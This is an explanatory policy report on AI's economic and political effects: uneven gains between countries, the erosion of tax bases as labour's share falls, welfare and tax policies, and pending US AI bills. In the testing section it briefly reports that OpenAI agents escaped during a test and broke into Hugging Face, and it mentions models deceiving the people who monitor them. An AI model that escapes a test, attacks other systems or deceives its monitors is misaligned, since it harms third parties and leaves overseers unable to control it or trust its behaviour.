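The UNDP and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) both expect richer countries to gain more from AI, but they measure different gaps.

The UNDP describes two gaps between countries. The capability gap is the difference in how well they can use AI to improve health, raise output and run public services. The vulnerability gap is the difference in how well they can withstand the harm, for example by paying to retrain displaced workers. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* says that two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, compared with about 5% in many poor ones. It warns that the gains from AI could be so uneven that poorer countries stop catching up, but it doesn't predict that they will become poorer. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) suggests that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth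 in Asia and the Pacific.

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index rates countries from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and law. Advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32 (Vota, 2026, *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready*). *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), describes two other gaps, in how much of each economy AI affects and in access to data and technology. In its model, AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

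In the latest IMF work, Barhoumi and colleagues consider two five-year scenarios, one with slow and uneven adoption and one in which AI spreads quickly and displaces workers early. Advanced economies are better placed in both. The scenarios were developed in a workshop to help governments prepare, so they are weaker evidence about the size of the gap than Cerutti and colleagues' model.

Even if AI raises incomes by twice as large a percentage in richer countries as in poorer ones, the gap between them may not change much. If one country's income per person is 50 times another's, and AI raises it by 4% in the richer country and 2% in the poorer one, the ratio rises only to 51. The UNDP's title alludes to the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled far ahead of others. For that to happen again, AI would have to raise incomes much more unevenly than in this example, or poorer countries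 would have to lose the export industries they rely on to catch up.

The two institutions' findings are not independent, because the UNDP uses the IMF's index. That index dates from 2023. It measures how ready a country is to use AI, so a country can score well while buying all its models from abroad. The UNDP's vulnerability gap comes closer to measuring dependence, but it lists weaknesses without combining them into a single score.

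Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, have tried to link the index to actual growth. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* compares industries across countries and finds the largest gains in industries that rely on knowledge and skilled labour. But its growth data cover only 2022 to 2023, when few companies had made much use of generative AI, so other advantages of these industries could explain part of the result. Another BIS publication, *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026), gives a more optimistic outlook than the IMF model and says that closing gaps in preparedness can help poorer countries catch up.

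### What buyers could gain

A country with few doctors may benefit more from cheap medical advice than a country with many. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits but did not show that patients recovered better.

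In a 2024 World Bank trial in Nigeria, pupils who used a chatbot in after-school lessons for six weeks scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher in tests than a comparison group. That group had no extra lessons, so the additional teaching time may explain some of the gain. In farming, apps can identify crop pests from photographs. But Schellekens puts AI's productivity gains at under 1% in agriculture, compared with 3% to 5% in finance, so countries where most people farm stand to gain less.

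Poorer countries also have fewer office jobs to lose. The IMF estimated that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies, 24% in emerging ones and 18% in low-income countries, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024). AI will therefore probably cause less immediate disruption in Rwanda than in Britain. The estimates are less reassuring for the Philippines, where exposed jobs bring in a large share of export earnings.

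Open-weight models can protect buyers from cut-offs and high prices, but running them takes chips, electricity and people who can maintain the system, and these are scarcest in the poorest countries.

### What national AI programmes buy

Governments can try to reduce their dependence on foreign data, models, chips or energy. The costs below are approximate and cover different things, from a research grant to a whole data centre.

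| Programme | What it helps secure | What still comes from abroad | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's SEA-LION models | Data and models for South-East Asian languages | The models it adapts, and chips | $52 million |
| IndiaAI Mission | Indian models and cheaper computing power | Most advanced chips | $1.25 billion over five years |
| Japan's support for the chipmaker Rapidus | Chip manufacturing | Key machines, such as those from the Dutch company ASML | $12 billion by 2025 |
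| Data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi | Energy and local computing power | American chips, which need export licences | About $50 billion per gigawatt |

Adapting a foreign model to local languages costs far less than building chips, and it gives people a better service even if no supplier ever cuts the country off. Singapore has done this with open-weight models from American and Chinese developers. Making chips reduces a deeper dependence, but Japan has spent billions of dollars on it without removing that dependence entirely.

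A country should also consider how quickly each kind of dependence could hurt it. A supplier can end online access in an afternoon, but chips the country already owns will normally keep working through an embargo. So the cheapest protection is probably to keep open-weight models on local chips for hospitals, banks and other essential services. A thousand chips at $40,000 each would cost $40 million, plus the cost of buildings, power and staff.

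Suppose losing access would cost a country $500 million and has a 4% chance of happening each year, an expected loss of $20 million a year. A backup that costs $15 million a year and prevents most of the damage is worth buying. A $250 million-a-year programme like India's would need other benefits to justify it, such as better services in local languages or new businesses. A country of 1.4 billion people can find those benefits more easily than a small one. Such a programme would not bring back a Manila call centre's foreign clients, because they can buy AI from any supplier.

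Rwanda has concentrated on using AI well. It has privacy laws in line with international standards and an office for responsible AI. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* finds that 24 countries are more ready for AI than expected, and Rwanda is the only low-income country among them. These measures could help Rwanda choose and supervise foreign suppliers, though it still depends on them. For countries with the least capacity, Schellekens recommends starting with electricity, internet access and AI tools that work offline, which a rural clinic could keep using when its connection fails.

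## What happens to public finances and democracy if labour matters less?

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so a government can lose revenue when income shifts from workers to owners, even if the economy doesn't shrink. Suppose a country has an income of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, and taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. The government collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, or 24. If labour's share falls to 40%, the government collects 12 from workers and 9 from owners, or 21. Income would have to grow by about 14% to bring revenue back to 24.

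Income would have to grow more if people also lost their jobs. If 8% of workers claimed benefits worth 40% of their old pay, the benefits would cost about 1.9, and income would have to grow by about 23% to cover both the benefits and the lost tax.

The US federal government depends heavily on taxing people's pay. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office projects that federal revenue will equal 17.5% of GDP in 2026. Individual income taxes will bring in 8.6% of GDP, payroll taxes 5.7% and corporate income taxes only 1.3%. Some of the individual income tax comes from dividends and capital gains, but payroll taxes fall only on earnings from work.

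### Can growth make up the difference?

CBO expects AI to raise US output by 1% by 2036, Fortune reports. In a rapid-growth scenario from the Yale Budget Lab, AI adds up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, an increase of 3.3%. The gain would be about twice as large if labour's share of income stayed at its 2026 level, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). John Iselin, who co-wrote the analysis, says in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) that without big changes to capital taxes the government will be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table".

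Over a longer period, who receives the gains can matter as much as their size. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) start from CBO's forecast that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% in thirty years, then add faster productivity growth from AI.

| Extra productivity growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
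|---|---|---|
| None | – | 175% of GDP |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 136% |
| 0.5 points | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 126% |
| 1 point | Only owners in the richest fifth | 126% |
| 1 point | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 81% |

Debt falls further when the gains go to the richest fifth, because they pay higher tax rates. But when owners receive all the gains, doubling the extra growth doesn't reduce debt any further, because the tax rate on those gains is much lower.

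These figures are probably too optimistic. They leave out extra benefits for people who lose their jobs. In the second row, only 2 of the 39 points of improvement come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let retired people and public services fall so far behind, because politicians have kept much of federal spending roughly level relative to GDP for decades.

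European governments could have the same problem. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models an EU economy that grows by 12% through automation. If health care, education and other public services grow as much as people want, the deficit rises by nearly 1% of the economy's output. If governments keep services at today's level, the deficit falls by 1.5%. Services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. If foreigners own the new machines, the deficit can rise even when services don't grow, because profits paid abroad escape many domestic taxes.

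The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, considers this worry overstated. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share fell dramatically for many years, and that this is unlikely because displaced workers find other jobs. They usually have in the past, but re-employment may not be enough to protect revenue. In Bastani and colleagues' model, everyone has a job and wages rise, yet labour's share still falls and the deficit grows.

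*Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), from the UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), illustrates what would happen if wages fell from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075–76. The OBR puts the average tax rate at 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits would cost the government nearly 4% of GDP a year. This scenario is at the upper end of what researchers have considered, and the OBR's main forecast assumes no shift. Even so, this loss would be less than half the pressure the OBR expects from other sources, mainly ageing, which push spending up by about 9% of GDP over the same period.

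Ieong, Saputra and colleagues at the Windfall Trust, an organisation that studies how to share AI's gains, reach a much gloomier estimate. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* simulates an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower, and the government ends up as much as 28% worse off once it supports displaced workers. The simulation accounts for profits that go abroad and gains that reach customers as free services, which are hard to tax. The 28% figure depends on several unfavourable assumptions all being right, so it is more useful as a warning about what could go wrong than as a forecast.

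### Taxing an economy with little paid work

Governments could raise taxes on wages to make up for a smaller labour share, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = L / (1 + εL)

L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%. The most that taxes on wages can raise is then 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, 33% when it is 40%, and under 10% when it is 10%. Governments collect far less today, so they have room to raise these taxes at first. That room disappears as labour's share approaches zero, although the sum collected could still rise if the economy grew enough.

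Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on a consumption tax, which applies to money from any source when its owner spends it. With a 25% tax, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 before tax, whether the $100 came from a salary or an inheritance. A tax on the ordinary return from investment would discourage people from building the machines that produce the income. Poor families spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so a consumption tax can take a larger share of it, but in the paper the revenue pays for an equal transfer to everyone.

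This could also stop working if AI systems used most of what they produced to build more AI, leaving little for people to buy. Korinek and Lockwood compare this case to a harvest, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people prefer having something now to later, which economists often put at around 4%. If the capital grew by 10% a year, people could take 4% and it would still grow by about 6%. This part of the paper is very speculative, because no economy has worked this way.

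Governments have changed their tax systems this much before. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) points out that the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax all followed major shifts in the economy, sometimes belatedly. But those governments needed healthy, educated citizens to work in factories and fight in wars. Governments might have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer need.

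### Would governments still serve people they don't need?

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments might not keep investing in their citizens if labour matters less. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a selfish reason to fund schools, hospitals and roads, because better-educated and healthier people earn more and pay more tax. If most of its revenue came from AI, that reason would disappear. Companies would also have less reason to train and pay people. *The Intelligence Curse* compares this with states that live on oil or minerals and neglect their citizens. Drago told the Limitless Podcast that governments wouldn't necessarily stop caring about ordinary people, but they would lose a strong economic incentive to care.

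*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond money. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order or join a protest. If AI did their jobs, a government could ignore the public more safely. People could also lose control of their culture if AI wrote most of what they read. Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. For example, companies that grow rich from AI could pay for lobbying that weakens the rules on AI, which would make them richer still.

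People could lose political influence without anyone planning it. Each employer, ministry or army that replaces people with AI may only be trying to save money or keep up with a rival. Elections could continue, but voters would have less bargaining power between them, because a strike has no effect when nobody needs the strikers' work.

Both works explain well what could weaken governments' interest in their citizens. They don't show how much of that interest depends on governments needing people's work, and how much depends on elections, law or a belief that people matter.

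### What oil-rich states show

Oil offers a partial test, because it lets a government raise money without much help from its people. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries were about 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers. But many of them were already autocratic before they had oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing income from oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

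Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and began keeping most of the profits. If they are right, the danger depends on governments receiving the money directly. AI profits currently go to private companies, so a government would have to tax or own those companies before it could live off AI as Kuwait lives off oil. Until then, it might depend on a few firms instead of its citizens, which could be just as bad for the citizens.

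Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969, more than fifty years after all adults had won the vote. The state saves its oil revenue in a fund now worth roughly $2 trillion and aims to spend only about 3% of it a year. Norwegians have kept both their democracy and a generous welfare state, which is strong evidence that a country with good institutions can receive a windfall without losing them. But Norway still pays for most public spending with ordinary taxes and needs its people to work, so it hasn't faced the situation Drago and Laine describe.

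The Gulf monarchies of Qatar and Kuwait don't need their citizens' taxes, yet they give them free health care and often a government job. This counts against the prediction that governments that don't rely on taxing their citizens will neglect everyone. However, these citizens have little say in how their rulers govern, and the foreign workers who make up most of the population get far less. People without work could therefore be comfortable and still depend on their rulers' goodwill.

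### How displaced workers vote

In democracies, people who lose out from economic change have often voted for parties that promise to reverse it. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) studied 76 elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007, comparing regions whose industries faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. To separate the effect of imports from that of local problems, they used the growth of Chinese exports to the US, which those problems could hardly have caused. A region whose exposure was one standard deviation higher gave radical-right parties about 1.7 percentage points more of the vote. That is a considerable increase for parties that averaged only about 5%, but it is too small to decide most elections.

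Trade and automation may change the result of a close election. Autor and colleagues estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) compared places with different mixes of industry and estimated that the same three states would have voted for Clinton if the use of industrial robots had stopped growing in the years before the election. Both estimates can be right because Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so a small shift from any cause could have changed the result.

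Violence has been a rarer response. In the "Captain Swing" riots of the 1830s, English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) found that riots were more common where farmers had adopted the machines, including where they had done so because the soil suited them, and less common where labourers could find other jobs. Jacopo Ponticelli and Voth found that European countries had over three episodes of unrest a year when they cut public spending by 5% of GDP or more, about twice as many as when spending was rising. Those cuts often came during economic crises, which can cause unrest themselves. Still, a government that responded to lost tax revenue by cutting benefits would risk unrest.

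Help for displaced workers can reduce voters' anger over job losses. Yotam Margalit (2011) found that American voters punished the sitting president less for jobs lost to trade in places where more of the affected workers had qualified for government retraining and income support.

All this evidence comes from farm and factory workers, and office workers displaced by AI may vote differently. But Americans are already uneasy about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. Dynan and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey that asked 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots do almost any job better and more cheaply than people. Two-thirds thought it would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should then get an income, 39% chose a guaranteed public job, 31% a monthly payment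 to every adult, and only 6% no general help from the government.

### Votes without work

Governments may keep supporting people whose work they don't need, and pensioners are the best evidence for this. Most no longer have jobs, but they vote in large numbers. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility expects state pension spending to rise from 5% of GDP to about 9% by 2075–76. About a third of the rise comes from the "triple lock", a promise to raise pensions each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%.

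Retirees are an imperfect comparison for people who have never found a job. Dynan and colleagues note that Americans see Social Security as something retirees have earned through a lifetime of work, which helps protect it from cuts. People who had never found a job would also be able to vote, but they couldn't say they had earned their benefits through work.

Arun Advani, a tax economist at Warwick University, says in the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* that AI could raise wages and cut the cost of public services if it made workers more productive instead of replacing them. Even if it replaced some, the economic gains could be large enough for governments to make up for the harm with the tools they already have.

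If AI replaced all workers, the economy would have to grow enormously to replace their pay and fund the government without a higher tax rate. In the example at the start of this section, workers take home 42 after tax and the government spends 24, so the government would need 66 to cover both. A 15% tax on capital would raise that much only if the country's income rose from 100 to 440. If income merely doubled, a 33% tax would be enough, but voters would have to win that increase from owners who no longer needed them as workers.

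## Which policies would reduce the risks?

A bookkeeper who loses her job to software needs money within weeks. A tax on AI companies could help pay for her benefits, but only if the government can get the money to her quickly. Neither the tax nor the benefits would stop a developer from releasing a model it had barely tested. Most proposals address only one of these problems.

### Replacing lost income

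Unemployment insurance is usually the quickest way to help people who lose their jobs, because governments already run it. Most American states pay about half of a worker's previous wage for up to 26 weeks, but they cap the payments, so well-paid office workers get a smaller share of their wages. Florida's cap in 2025 was $275 a week, or 14% of the pay of a programmer who had earned $2,000 a week. The payments help households keep spending while they last. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel (2019) found in bank records that household spending fell by about 12% when benefits ran out.

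The main objection to higher unemployment benefits is that people may look for work less urgently. This does less economic harm when jobs are scarce, because another unemployed person fills the vacancy. A bigger weakness is that unemployment insurance excludes most people who have never had a job, the group AI seems to have hurt most so far.

Wage insurance pays people who find a new job at lower pay. The US offered it to some workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign trade, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. They could receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, without having to retrain. A clerk whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 a year could get $5,000 a year, which would raise her income from 75% to 87.5% of her old wage.

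Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time without a job. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the programme paid for itself even on conservative assumptions. For example, if the offer gets the clerk into work six months sooner, the government saves $10,400 in benefits at $400 a week, slightly more than the $10,000 it pays her in wage insurance.

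Critics of wage insurance worry that recipients will rush into unsuitable jobs and stay badly paid after the payments end, a risk that NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* also raises. Recipients' higher long-run earnings suggest that this didn't happen to most of them. But wage insurance can't help if no one is hiring. The American scheme also excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, which would rule out many displaced professionals. Congress let the scheme lapse for new applicants in 2022.

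Retraining has a more uneven record. Kenneth Fortson, Dana Rotz and colleagues (2017) ran a large randomised trial of the main federal job-training programmes and found that access to training money did not clearly raise earnings after 30 months. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied workers displaced by trade, whose cases were assigned more or less at random to strict or lenient officials. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year. They also received unemployment benefits for longer, so training may not explain the whole gain.

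Programmes that train people for specific jobs with local employers do better. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34%, mostly by getting people into better-paid industries. But these programmes select applicants carefully, so a version open to everyone might achieve less. One of the most successful programmes, in New York, trained people for entry-level computer support, work that AI may take over. It is safer to train people for a specific employer's current vacancies than for an occupation that seemed promising a few years earlier.

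### What cash can and can't do

Cash payments reach people the other schemes miss, including graduates who have never had a job. In one of the most generous American trials, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years whether or not they worked, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments reduced work by one to two hours a week and the share of people in the labour force by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar received, a household's other income fell by about 28 cents, so an extra $11,400 a year left it roughly $8,200 better off.

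The payments didn't lead people to better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour and found no significant increase in degrees or new businesses. Recipients felt better in the first year, but not in the second or third.

These results are evidence against the fear that cash makes people stop working altogether. Luke Shaefer, who helps run a cash programme in Michigan, told The 19th (2024) that it was hard to call the effects on employment "anything but modest". By contrast, Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. The trial provides little evidence that cash will help displaced people rebuild a career. Its participants were 21 to 40 years old and had an average household income of $29,900, so a laid-off analyst with a mortgage might respond differently.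 For someone who had earned $90,000 a year, $1,000 a month replaces 13% of the lost pay.

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, which is 10% of GDP and more than half of federal revenue. A negative income tax costs less because it pays only people with low incomes. With a guarantee of $12,000 that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $10,000 would get $7,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached $24,000. The drawback is that recipients would keep only 50 cents of each extra dollar they earned, before other taxes. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, compared 24 policies and favoured a plan built on a negative income tax. Its ranking is weak evidence compared with a trial because it relied on an automated evaluation.

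Bruenig (2026) sees less need for new policies, arguing in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that welfare states already have ways to support people without jobs, and that more productive technology makes this easier to afford. The editor's introduction points out that most Americans, including children and retired people, don't have a job at any given time. This is a good argument that a country could support displaced workers, but it doesn't show that voters would choose to do it.

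### Sperling's case for jobs instead

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, thinks the government should aim to ensure that everyone who wants a job has one. In *On AI* (2026), he criticises basic income, AI dividends and equal grants of shares for undervaluing what people get from work besides money. He also argues that full employment raises pay by forcing employers to compete for staff, and that equal payments to everyone would use up the money needed to create jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend revenue from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

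His historical example is the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men on public land in the 1930s. He cites research finding that participants lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. President Roosevelt's aides told him that sending people money could be much cheaper, which is still the main objection to public jobs programs. If each job cost $50,000 a year including supervision, employing the 15 million people whom Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace would cost $750 billion a year. Sending the same people $12,000 each would cost $180 billion.

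Sperling can reply that the country would get childcare and home help for the extra money, and that the total is less than a quarter of the cost of paying every adult. Matching people to the work is a harder problem, because few unemployed office workers switch to other kinds of work, and some would be bad at caring for the elderly. A government could reasonably pay cash first, because it is quick, and expand public jobs if people still couldn't find work after several months.

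### Sharing the gains

Much of the gain from AI takes the form of rising share prices, and the US taxes that gain only when the owner sells. If the owner dies first, the heirs owe no income tax on the increase up to that point. A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $10 billion can borrow against them, live on the loan and never pay income tax on the $9 billion. Taxing large gains at death would close this gap without requiring private companies to be valued every year.

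The usual objection to capital taxes is that rich people and companies will move abroad. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2024) studied wealth taxes in Scandinavia and estimated that a one-percentage-point increase in the top rate reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2% in the long run. Companies can shift profits more easily than people can move. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups, which include most of the leading AI companies, from its main provisions.

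A tax on AI use would collect money each time a customer pays for a model. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a rate of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue, and acknowledged that the tax wasn't in his economic interest. Three percent of Anthropic's recent annualised revenue of $68 billion is about $2 billion, or less than $8 per American adult. A higher rate would raise more, but it would also fall on a hospital that uses AI to read more scans without cutting staff. Companies could avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own computers, unless the government also taxed chips or data centres.

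Public wealth funds give citizens a share of profits without waiting for a tax on those profits. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. A national fund that spent 4% of its value each year would need $10 trillion to pay every American adult about $1,500 a year.

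Such a fund also works as insurance, because its shares would be worth most if AI companies made enormous profits by replacing workers. The insurance fails if AI displaces people while competition keeps the developers' profits low. In that case the gains would probably go to the firms that use AI, so a fund that owned shares in every kind of company would be safer. Critics add that a government that owns shares in AI companies may hesitate to regulate those companies. Norway reduces that danger by investing its oil fund abroad and limiting ministers' influence over the fund's managers.

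Some plans give people shares directly. Under a 2025 law, American children born from 2025 to 2028 receive $1,000 each in an investment account. At 5% a year after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by age 18. That is too little to replace a wage, but the account could grow to a useful sum if governments or employers added to it every year. The program does not help adults who lose their jobs in the next few years.

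### Discouraging excessive automation

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax on each automated task corrects excessive automation, but a basic income doesn't. The law would have to define an automated task, and firms could get around any simple definition. For example, a government might list the tasks people did in each job before AI and tax an insurer for every claim that software settles from start to finish. The insurer could then have a clerk approve each decision in ten seconds and say that a person still does the task. A new insurer that had never employed claims staff would have no earlier jobs to use as a baseline, and if it were exempt from the tax, it could undercut the older firm.

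Payroll is easier to measure. A tax could apply when a firm's wage bill falls relative to its sales, but the tax would also fall on a bakery that raised its prices or hired an outside cleaning company.

A less ambitious reform would be to stop taxing machines more lightly than labour. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the US taxed labour at an effective rate of at least 25%, and software and equipment at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. They calculated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. This reform would not require anyone to decide which tasks count as automated, but higher taxes on equipment would also discourage investment that makes workers more productive, such as a better scanner for a radiologist.

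Any automation tax could push firms abroad. For services sold at home, the government can base the tax on where the customer lives, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by running its software in Ireland. Exporters would still be at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that don't pay the tax. A broad automation tax would be premature in 2026 because researchers don't yet know the right rate, or even whether a subsidy would be better. Taxing workers and machines equally would do less damage than a broad automation tax if fears about AI proved wrong.

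### Testing, reporting and liability

A rule that requires tests before release takes away a developer's reason to skip them, because its rivals have to wait too. How well the rule works depends on the testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government's testing centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every leading model. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

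Tests before public release can also come too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped during a test, before any customer had used them. To prevent another case like that, a rule would have to cover what companies do with models internally.

Releasing a model in stages catches some faults that tests miss. A fault that harms one user in 10,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in a trial with 100 users. If the developer then releases the model to 50,000 people, the fault will harm about five of them, compared with 5,000 in a release to 50 million. Staged release works well for mistakes that affect one customer at a time, but badly for a model that can attack other computers. It can't work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the published parameters.

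Incident reports let companies learn from one another's failures. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, who get some protection from penalties in return. An early draft of a federal AI law also covered dangerous incidents that had not yet hurt anyone, while California's and New York's laws generally require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But unlike the state laws, the draft did not cover incidents in which models deceive the people monitoring them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft set penalties of $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The trade group NetChoice objects that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. Confidential reports to the regulator, with a short public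 summary, would address most of that concern.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms that inspectors didn't think to test for, provided it could afford to pay the damages. Lawmakers could therefore require developers to hold money in reserve or carry insurance, if insurers will sell it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state proposals shifted towards transparency after a dispute over a California liability bill. Transparency rules are easier to pass because they cost companies less, but publishing a safety plan doesn't compensate people who are harmed.

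### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

American competition law bans agreements that restrict trade, and two developers that agreed to delay their next models would be restricting supply. Wanting to improve safety may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

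Antitrust law is strict for good reasons. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. AI companies could similarly use a safety agreement to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer. Sharing test results carries less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. For anything stronger, Congress could exempt only published agreements approved by a regulator, or it could impose a delay in releases itself so that the companies wouldn't need to agree.

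A country can pay benefits, train workers and create jobs on its own. It can also test any model sold within its borders, wherever the developer is based. Taxes on profits work better when other countries adopt them too. Limits on how fast AI develops need international agreement most, because foreign developers could otherwise continue at the same pace. The US–China talks have not produced such limits.

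### American law in December 2026

By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three proposals to regulate frontier developers now matter most. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

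| Proposal | Who tests models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Covers internal use and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The original FRONTIER Act, which went to committee in July, had sponsors from both parties. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and would have overridden some new state laws. Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three current proposals with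 a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says companies should show "they've done their homework" before their AI is widely used.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the race between developers. It would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals, but note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. All three proposals are about dangerous models, and their main provisions wouldn't replace lost wages.

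The White House is acting faster than Congress. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the administration's supposedly voluntary tests already amount to a licensing system.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The Act would slow both job losses and the race between AI developers, but it would also delay any medical or economic benefits, and foreign developers could continue.

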